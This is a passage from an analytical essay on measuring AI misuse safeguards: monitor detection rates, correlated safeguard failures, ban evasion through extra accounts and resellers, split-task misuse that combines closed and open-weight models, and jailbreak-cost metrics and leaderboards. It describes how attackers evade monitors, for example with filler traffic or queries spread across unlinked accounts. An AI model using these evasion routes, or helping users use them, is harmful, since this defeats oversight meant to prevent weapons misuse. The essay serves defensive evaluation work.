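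O'Gara called the 5% "precision" in his reply, but it is the detection rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is about 0.1% in this example. With ten true flags a day, 5% precision would allow only 200 flags a day in total, and a developer aiming for that would need a far better monitor than Greenblatt's.

The formula applies to honest customers too. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of drawing at least one flag. An agent that takes 1,000 steps on one instruction has the same chance if the monitor checks every step separately, so most harmless runs of this length would go to a reviewer. A developer with many agents on its service has to set the acceptable false positive rate per run, not per step, or the number of reviews becomes unmanageable.

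False flags also affect some users more than others, because a virologist's work looks more like an attack than an accountant's does. Researchers who keep getting flagged can switch to a competitor, which gives a company a commercial reason to loosen its monitors.

### Many attackers

If a defender has a 99.4% chance of catching each of 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%.

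Greenblatt anticipated this objection. He proposed a rule that the company must either close the service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with its models are open at once. If attackers come one after another and the monitors work as assumed, there is only about a 2% chance that someone has already escaped by the time the fourth case opens. The rule is much less effective if many people start at the same time, since they could all finish before investigators have opened four cases.

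The rule also reacts slowly when the monitors are bad. If the true detection rate is 0.1% instead of 5%, the service catches fewer than 10% of attackers who send a hundred queries, so by its fourth case about 38 others will have got through. The developer can't tell from a small number of cases alone whether few people are trying or the monitors are missing them.

The rule also can't work if nobody reports the cases. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, an article in The Decoder relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, describes hundreds of users who reportedly asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons after the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, which the law didn't require. Many of these people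 were probably curious or testing the system. Still, a count of FBI investigations would have stayed at zero, so a developer would do better to count its own confirmed cases.

### Whether attackers can fool the monitors

O'Gara mainly objected that the monitors are models too, so attackers can fool them. He pointed out that adversarial attacks often beat detection systems in half or even all attempts. Greenblatt doubted that those attacks had faced several different monitors, and suspected that the attackers had been free to keep trying. O'Gara answered that others had had similar success against models like Claude, which had several defences, though to his knowledge Claude's developer didn't ban people who tried. He agreed that bans would probably help a lot.

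He also thought that a monitor of the time could probably meet Greenblatt's two figures. He worried that attacks, particularly those using images, would improve until they regularly beat monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt thought images mattered less in biology, because some of the monitors could ignore them and judge the model's written answer. But in 2023, as O'Gara said, nobody had publicly built or tested a system like this, so neither could settle the question with evidence.

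A 95% success rate against the monitors isn't fatal by itself, since it is exactly what Greenblatt assumed. The danger is an attack that works every time. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that the monitors never detect, and the other nine face the usual 5% detection rate. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker escapes over 100 queries is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95^100 = 10.5%

The average detection rate in this group is 4.5%. Putting that average into the formula gives an escape chance of 1%, about ten times too low. Sending more queries doesn't expose the attackers who have the method. At 1,000 queries, the formula gives an escape chance of practically zero, while the true figure is still 10%.

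Any variation between attackers shifts the result in this direction, because the most skilled attackers account for most of the escapes. The worst case would be a universal jailbreak that also fools the monitors, because the share of attackers who have it could rise well above one in ten once someone publishes it. The developer can't measure that share from its logs, because the only attempts marked as suspicious are those the monitors noticed.

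### Monitors that fail together

Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different things. If one monitor misses a share m₁ of harmful queries and another misses m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is zero, the second term vanishes and the developer can simply multiply the two rates.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out miss the same harmful actions. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% on its own. When it was paired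 with one of those judges, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also found that a safeguard's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. This supports Greenblatt's idea of differing monitors, but suggests that the monitors should work in different ways, not merely use different language models. However, nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% on one set of actions they weren't designed for.

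Safeguards work considerably less well against an attacker who adapts to them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open-weight model, first separately and then together, using attack software that had information on which defences were in place. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, reduced that to 3%. Each of the other six left the success rate between 65% and 75%.

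Testing those six separately overstated how well they would work together. Multiplying their rates predicts that 14% of attempts would get past all of them. The researchers got a better estimate, 47%, by counting the requests that had beaten every one of the six in separate attacks. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so stacking lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 that the better estimate predicted.

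Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get answered by the unprotected model. This difference accounted for 71% of the association between the six weaker safeguards, so the experiment doesn't show that particular kinds of safeguard share a weakness. But a developer who multiplies their miss rates will get the wrong result, whatever causes the overlap.

The effectiveness of the strongest safeguard also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a second method, in which another language model reworded each request after seeing how the target replied. This method used about 24 versions per request, compared with about 720 for the first, but got past the safeguard model 19% of the time instead of 3%. A developer who had tested only the first method would have overestimated how well its best safeguard worked.

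Adding safeguards also led to more refusals for honest users. The seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, while the unprotected model refused 8%. One safeguard, set by its makers to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of this set. A false positive rate measured on general traffic could therefore be far lower than the rate for biologists, whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones.

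These results don't refute Greenblatt's plan, because the target models were small and old, each attack was a single message, and the software could try hundreds of wordings without losing an account. On a monitored service with a 5% detection rate, at least one of 720 tries would almost certainly be flagged. But an attacker could search for a working prompt on a private mock-up first, as Greenblatt's red teams would.

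### Reviews that come too late

A flag does nothing until someone acts on it. If the attacker sends s more queries while a flagged one waits for review, the flag has to fall within the first n − s queries to stop the attempt in time, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^(n − s)

An attacker who needs 100 queries and sends 20 a day will finish in five days. If reviewing a flag takes two days, the first flag has to come within the first 60 queries to catch the attacker in time, and the chance of that is 95%. If review takes four days, the flag has to come within the first 20 queries, and the chance falls to 64%. An agent could send all 100 queries before anyone reviews the first flag.

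Pausing the account at the first flag would restore the original 99.4% chance, but it would also interrupt thousands of honest users a day on a large service. Pausing only after three flags is closer to what Greenblatt suggested. With a 5% detection rate, that pause would happen in 88% of hundred-query attempts, though sometimes near the end of the attempt.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors flag an agent's work at the right moment. They assembled about 6,200 conversations, partly simulated by a language model, and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones. The window runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until the action that completes the attacker's goal. A monitor scores only if its first flag falls inside the window.

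When users split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still rated a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. However, all 17 monitor set-ups tested timed their first flag poorly on these tasks. The timing measure gives no credit for flags that come too early, even though an early flag can stop an attacker, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the harm went ahead. But a developer can't infer from a monitor's overall accuracy that it will catch an attacker in time.

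### Bans and new accounts

Suppose an attacker needs to send 100 queries and loses one account at each detection. The chance of finishing is 0.6% with one account, 12% with three accounts used one after another, and 62% with six. Identity checks therefore matter about as much as the monitors. Running several accounts at the same time raises further problems, which the next section covers.

OpenAI's handling of a Canadian user shows how both bans and police referrals can fail. The company's systems flagged the account for possibly furthering violence, and it banned the user in June 2025. Seal (2026) reported in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* that OpenAI considered telling the police but found no credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter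 evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reported that the company had systems meant to stop banned users from returning, but discovered the user's second account only after police had named the shooter. Neither report describes ChatGPT giving practical help with the attack, so the case is evidence about enforcement, not uplift.

OpenAI described its procedure two months later in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may take steps to detect new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, although it says its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention a target or a date. Under Greenblatt's plan, any evidence of bioterrorism leads to a referral. That lower bar seems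 better suited to weapons work, which may take months and might not look imminent until it's nearly done.

### What developers disclose

Developers have since built much of what Greenblatt described. OpenAI protects its models against computer crime with refusal training, classifiers that run on the service, and "offline detection and threat disruption". Some of its safeguards also depend on the user's record. If an account sends many biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything the account sends to certain models. Where these checks cover both ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, activity in one affects the other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

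With these measures, p is no longer constant across queries. A suspicious request can raise the detection rate for later ones, which makes a long attempt riskier than the formula implies. The extra checks are temporary, though new risky activity can prolong them. They therefore slow a patient attacker down, but bans are still needed.

Bans are harder to enforce when customers reach the model through another company's product. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI can block the identifier a developer has assigned to a user if it sees suspicious biology or chemistry activity. OpenAI relies on the developer to stop that person from opening a new account. A developer whose users repeatedly break the rules can lose access altogether, which gives the developer a reason to check new accounts.

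Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The newer figure is about 63,000 bans a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 650 people working full time, so software probably makes most of these decisions.

Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000. That is about 11% of appeals but under 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because people banned by mistake may not appeal, and the total includes people who broke ordinary terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more customers or stricter enforcement. To estimate p, Anthropic would also have to report how many harmful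 queries its monitors missed, which it could learn only by having testers send harmful queries and counting how many got through.

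## Checking for work spread over accounts, tasks and other models

A developer can count only the queries that reach its own service. A query budget does not limit an attacker who can use more accounts, split the task into pieces that a monitor can't recognise as dangerous, or take the work to another model. The developer can test how easy each of these is.

### How many accounts an attacker can get

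An attacker who spreads queries over several accounts loses less from each flag, though each query is still as easy to detect. At a 5% detection rate, a single account yields 19 answers on average before the first flag. If the attacker divides 100 queries among 20 accounts, and each flag leads to a ban on one account only, they get about 86 answers.

Splitting queries across accounts weakens rules that wait for several flags even more. A pause after three flags would interrupt 88% of hundred-query attempts made from one account. If the attacker instead sends five queries from each of 20 accounts, the chance that at least one account collects three flags is about 2%. The original figures apply again if the developer can tell that the 20 accounts belong to one person. How well these rules work therefore depends on how many accounts an attacker can run without the developer linking them.

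That number depends on the price of an account. Clymer and colleagues allow their novice just under $30,000, which would buy about 600 accounts at an invented price of $50 each. An unlinked account would have to cost about $15,000 to limit this novice to one. At just under $5,000 each, the novice could afford six, enough for a 62% chance of sending all 100 queries. A developer can find the real price by giving testers the budget of each type of attacker and having them open or buy as many accounts as they can. The developer should record what each account cost, how long it took to get, and how many accounts its own systems linked.

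Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides some evidence about well-funded attackers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total of over 16 million averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is within the range Greenblatt assumed for a whole attempt to build a biological weapon.

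Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A limit on accounts did little to restrain attackers with a company's budget. The volume and coordination of their traffic exposed them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

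Anthropic was accusing its competitors, and it published totals without the underlying records, although it said industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. Its report is also weak evidence about novices. It gives no price for an account. The individual requests concerned things like programming and data analysis, so they would not stand out to a monitor looking for weapons work. After a ban, the companies only had to replace the account, whereas a novice asking about pathogens would risk a police investigation.

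Resellers could still help a novice, who would need only money to get an account that the developer can't trace to them. If a reseller sends many people's requests through the same account, that account's history also covers all of them instead of one person. Testers should therefore try getting access through resellers as well as through the developer's sign-up page.

### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

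Even with a single account, an attacker may be able to hide a harmful task by dividing it into requests that each look harmless, possibly across several models. This is called split-task misuse, and it doesn't require much sophistication. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes an attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT separate questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, without directly asking how to build a bomb.

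Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, give a formal threat model for using several models together. The attacker has a set of models M and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is the harmful thing they want and 0 if it isn't. At turn n, the attacker looks at the transcript τ of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, and chooses the next prompt and model:

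a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The model returns an output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1 and fails after N unsuccessful turns. N works like a query budget, except that it covers every model in M, so a developer that serves only one of them can't count all the turns.

An attacker gains from combining models with different strengths, such as a developer's strong model that can do difficult work but refuses harmful requests, and a weak open-weight model that accepts harmful requests but can only do easy work. Many harmful tasks consist of hard, harmless parts and easy, harmful parts, so the attacker gives the hard parts to the strong model and the easy parts to the weak one. The strong model does only harmless work, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

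Jones and colleagues point out that this matters only if the attacker is bounded. An attacker who could produce the harmful output alone could get any model to copy it out, which would prove nothing about the model. They describe two natural cases of a bounded attacker. In one, the misuse has to be automated, so a person must fix the strategy in advance. In the other, the models are superhuman, so a person couldn't do the work unaided.

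The main experiment used 300 tasks, each to write a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, refused nearly all of them and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually tried but never succeeded on more than about 3%. Together, the two models succeeded on 43%.

The gain from adding the strong model depended on which weak model it was paired with. The open-weight Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, a gain of about 25 percentage points instead of 40. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with the smallest model in its family lowered the pair's success with Llama 2 70B only from 43% to 39%. Replacing Llama 2 70B with the smaller Llama 2 13B instead lowered it to 4%. On these tasks the weak model limited the pair's success, so better open-weight models would have helped the attacker more than a better Claude. A language model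 wrote the tasks, another judged the answers, and all of these models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

Brown and colleagues built a harder test, with 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity. They kept a question only if several strong models without safety training agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the questions they generated survived. They define uplift as

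Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is the set of tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The biology results for four of the seven strong models were:

| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with the best split-task attack |
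|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

The weak model performed at about the level of guessing, which is 25% if each question has four options. Measured from that baseline, the uplift from GPT-5 was about 26 percentage points. Using GPT-5's score of 1% as the baseline would give 50 points, but that score counts refusals as wrong answers. Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, the model that was hardest to jailbreak, so better refusal training may push attackers towards splitting.

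Splitting harmless questions that the strong model would answer directly made the results worse, so extra calls to that model don't explain the gain. But answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a weapons project, and the "correct" answers were those that models agreed on, not ones an expert had checked. The gain was smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions.

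A developer can run a similar test on its own model. It should let a red team split tasks between that model and the best available open-weight model, then subtract what the team achieves with the open-weight model alone from the combined result. If the remaining uplift is large, the developer can't assume that its monitor will recognise the queries in the attacker's budget as harmful.

### Tracking a user's history

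A monitor that reads one request at a time is poor at detecting harmful tasks split across several requests. Brown and colleagues scored monitors by how often they rated a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.50. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split tasks.

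An obvious improvement is to judge a user's recent requests together. This worked when half of the requests were harmful, but an attacker could send enough harmless filler to push the harmful ones out of the recent history. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's history, however old they were, and asked a model to judge them as a group. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard. The more capable judge made better use of the history, so current models would probably do even better. However, filler substantially raised the number of false flags for every monitor they tested.

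With a score of 0.86, a developer would still have to miss most attackers or block many honest users. If the ratings of attackers and honest users follow bell curves of equal width (which Brown and colleagues don't assume), a threshold that flags 0.1% of honest users would catch about 6% of attackers, and one that flags 1% would catch about 21%. These are rates per user, whereas Greenblatt's 5% was a rate per query that built up over a hundred queries. The monitor checks again after each new request, but each check covers mostly the same 30 requests, so repeated checks add less than independent ones would.

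The comparison was demanding because the harmless requests also came from questions about hazardous subjects. Results on ordinary traffic could be much better.

Tracking history also requires the developer to know which requests come from the same person. If an attacker sends five queries from each of 20 accounts, the monitor gets 20 short histories and may flag none of them. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts costs money and creates new patterns that a developer can detect, but they don't estimate those costs. To test the monitor, the developer's red team should split tasks into parts, mix them with different amounts of ordinary traffic, and spread them over different numbers of accounts. The developer should then measure how many attackers the monitor flags before they finish, at a false positive rate the developer can tolerate.

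### When an open-weight model can do the same work

Limits on a service don't constrain an attacker who can do the whole job with an open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has a model's parameters can often undo its refusal training easily. When one open-weight model refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

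How long a limit holds therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry for Epoch AI, concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

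| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 separate cyber tasks | 4 months for the best open-weight model |
| AISI, mid-2026 | long simulated attacks on networks | just under 7 months for the best open-weight model |
| Barry, October 2026 | cyber, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates suggest that a strict query limit on a model released in January could stop being useful between May and August. For work that an older model could already do, the limit may already be useless at release. The lag also restricts how much effort safeguards can impose, because someone who expects a suitable open-weight model in four months has no reason to spend five months getting past a monitor.

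AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a developer can't use them to estimate how long a limit on biology would hold. AISI also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in cyber ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies between tasks, even within cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test of an open-weight model from Moonshot. On a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading US models. It never gained full control of a target, while the US models did so in 20 of 41 cases. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, which AISI estimates would take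 a human expert about 20 hours. A threat model should therefore compare models on the harmful task itself, because an open-weight model that lags on average may already be able to do it.

Open-weight models can also weaken a limit before they catch up. Lag estimates compare models working alone, but an attacker who splits a task needs the open-weight model only for the harmful parts. Open-weight models may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $30,000 budget would buy roughly 350 attempts with Claude, 650 with GLM-5.2 or 25,000 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack.

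These models can already do some attack work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A developer's service may still help an attacker who has an equally good model at home. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose own computer runs a model at a hundredth of the service's speed. The service would still provide a lot of uplift for an agent that has to take thousands of steps, but very little for someone who needs 30 answers. A developer should rerun its tests whenever a leading open-weight model comes out, and stop relying on a query limit once that model can do the work well enough and fast enough.

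### Identity checks, shared signals and delayed releases

OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration gives a monitor a stable identity to track, but it does little against split-task misuse if the attacker can get the hard but harmless parts done on the ordinary service. To prevent that, a developer would have to check the identities of many more customers.

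Such checks can shut out people with good reasons to use a model, including independent researchers, students and anyone without the right documents. Blocking defenders can also send them to models that nobody monitors. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards kept the leading US models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face said it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

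These checks also put privacy at risk. A developer that holds both a customer's passport and their questions has a record that a hacker could steal or a government could demand. The method Brown and colleagues tested needs only 30 requests per user, but they are the ones that look most incriminating. It also blocks all further requests from a flagged user. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service with a million honest users would wrongly block 1,000 of them, so a person should review a flag before it leads to a ban.

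Identity checks seem most justified for help with the riskiest biology, which few people need. They are harder to justify for general programming help, where they would burden millions of people and a determined attacker could often use an open-weight model instead.

Sharing signals between developers helps most with finding linked accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. A payment method that appears in fraudulent accounts at two companies can help both. But account signals don't reveal a split task if each company has seen only one harmless piece. The companies would have to pool the text of conversations to put the pieces together, and most of those conversations would come from honest customers. Even then, they would miss whatever the attacker ran on a private computer.

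Sharing also spreads mistakes. If companies share cases automatically, someone banned by mistake at one company could lose access to several services at once. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a human reviewer has confirmed, and by passing on corrections when an appeal succeeds.

Delaying an open release gives defenders some time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks would lengthen a four-month lag by about an eighth. The extra time is useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws, and Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400. A delay would probably help less in biology, because defenders can't counter a pathogen with a software update. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the parameters were public.

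A developer can also filter dangerous material from the training data before releasing a model. This seems more promising for biology, which depends on specialised knowledge, than for computer crime, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Its value would depend on how hard it is for an attacker to put the missing knowledge back. A developer can test this before release but can't correct it afterwards.

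Governments could go further and restrict open releases. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider this for models built through unauthorised distillation. Both companies sell closed models that compete with open ones, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Honest users would also lose out under such restrictions. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending any data to its developer, and that some safety research requires access to the parameters. An American rule might keep such models off American services, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

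## Measuring what it costs to get past safeguards

A developer that assumes attackers have a limited budget needs to know what they can achieve against its safeguards within that budget. Most published tests don't show this. They report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer, but often leave out how many tries the attack needed.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

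The same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on how many tries an attacker gets. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering. With three tries, attack software succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, nearly a sixfold difference. With ten tries, the success rates were 90.8% and 38.3%, less than a two-and-a-half-fold difference.

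Commercial models vary in the same way. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models, using about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could rephrase after a refusal. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with about 18% of single prompts but in 73% of conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all in conversations, about 8%. A customer who compared only the single-prompt scores could easily pick a model that is more vulnerable in conversations than one they rejected.

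### Success within a fixed number of calls

The simplest remedy is to give every attack the same number of tries. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, allow each attack B calls to the target model per harmful request:

ASR@B = requests answered within B calls / all requests tried

Query budgets count calls to the target model because every attack has to make them, developers limit them, and testers can count them. Some researchers estimate total computing instead, but outsiders can't do this reliably for a closed model. A computing total would also treat work on the attacker's own machine as equivalent to a call that the developer can see.

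The query budget B can change which attack ranks higher. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second language model to improve its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tries random variations. Within 100 calls, the random attack succeeded on 96.0% and the first attack on 91.5%. The first attack is therefore the greater concern for a developer that bans people after a few suspicious calls, but a developer that rarely bans anyone should worry about both.

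Of the attacks that He and colleagues tested, the one that made the fewest calls to the target models averaged 3.9 per request across five models, but it also made many calls to the attacker's own model. No attack that relied on a second model made the fewest calls of both kinds.

B applies to each request, not to a whole project. Someone who needs 100 answers, at an average of 3.9 calls each, will make about 390 calls. In their main comparison, He and colleagues also used an automated safety classifier to decide what counted as a success, but an answer can be unsafe without being useful to an attacker.

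Public trackers have started to state their budgets too. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page take over an AI agent within 15 attacks. The results ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These attacks target the agent's user, so they aren't misuse in the sense used here. But the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

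### Discounting successes that took more effort

Another approach keeps a single score but gives less credit for a slow success. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, score a failure as 0 and a success as

1 − 0.2 × (extra calls / maximum extra calls)²

A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses every call scores 0.8. The score is easy to compare with an ordinary success rate, but it gives little weight to the number of calls an attack takes, which developers need to know. Safeguards that force an attacker to make 250 calls instead of one can lower the score by only a fifth.

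The maximum also seems to differ between attacks. One method ran for its full 20 rounds every time, and all three of its results fell by exactly a fifth, such as from 60% to 48%. Another method could run for up to 250 rounds. If each is compared with its own maximum, a success on the last of 250 calls scores the same as one on the last of 20. Menon and Cheng tested only small, old open-weight models, but the formula would have the same problem with new ones.

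### Expected cost per success

The most useful of these measures for setting a budget is the expected cost per success:

cost per success = average cost of an attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose each attempt against a protected model takes 40 calls and succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker will need 40 / 0.2 = 200 calls per success on average. If an attempt on the same model without safeguards takes 5 calls and succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 calls per success. The safeguards therefore multiply the number of calls an attacker needs by 32. Comparing only the success rates would show a fourfold improvement, because it ignores that each attempt also takes eight times as many calls.

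Miah and colleagues calculated this multiplier for their trained model against seven attack methods. It ranged from 3.1 to 122. The largest figure is uncertain because that attack succeeded on only about 2 of 120 harmful requests, and one more success would have reduced the multiplier to about 81. Attackers can also choose their method, so the highest multiplier is usually the least relevant. For another defence in the same test, the multiplier was 31 against one attack and only 1.1 against another.

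The seven multipliers can't be averaged or converted into dollars, because Miah and colleagues counted turns for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of search for others. A developer should measure the effort the easiest attack takes before and after adding a safeguard, using the same unit, and check how the safeguard affects honest users. One version of the trained model let through less than 1% of one type of attack but refused 36.7% of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The final version let through 20.8% of those attacks and refused 7.0% of the questions.

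### From cost to the chance of getting through unnoticed

A higher cost in calls gives the monitor more chances to detect the attacker. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) combines the two in a formula for the chance that at least one attacker gets through:

L = 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^(k(1 − s)/s))^A

Here p is the share of tries that the defender detects, s is the chance that one try breaks a defence, k is the number of defences, and A is the number of attackers. The term (1 − s)/s is the average number of failed tries before a success. With one defence, 200 tries per success and a 1% detection rate, one attacker has about a 13.5% chance of getting through unnoticed. With ten attackers, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets through unnoticed.

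This estimate is too optimistic because the formula uses the average number of tries, and some attackers are lucky. In the worked example above, the average is 200 calls, but one attacker in five would succeed with a budget of 40. Allowing for luck raises the estimated chance of getting through unnoticed from 13.5% to about 29% for one attacker, and from 77% to 97% for ten.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

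FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that measures safeguards by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

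They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half advanced to a test with 24 requests, and those that passed again were tested on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

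| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The true counts are probably somewhat higher. Timm and colleagues used automated judges, and when people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had missed about 24% of the real successes but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes.

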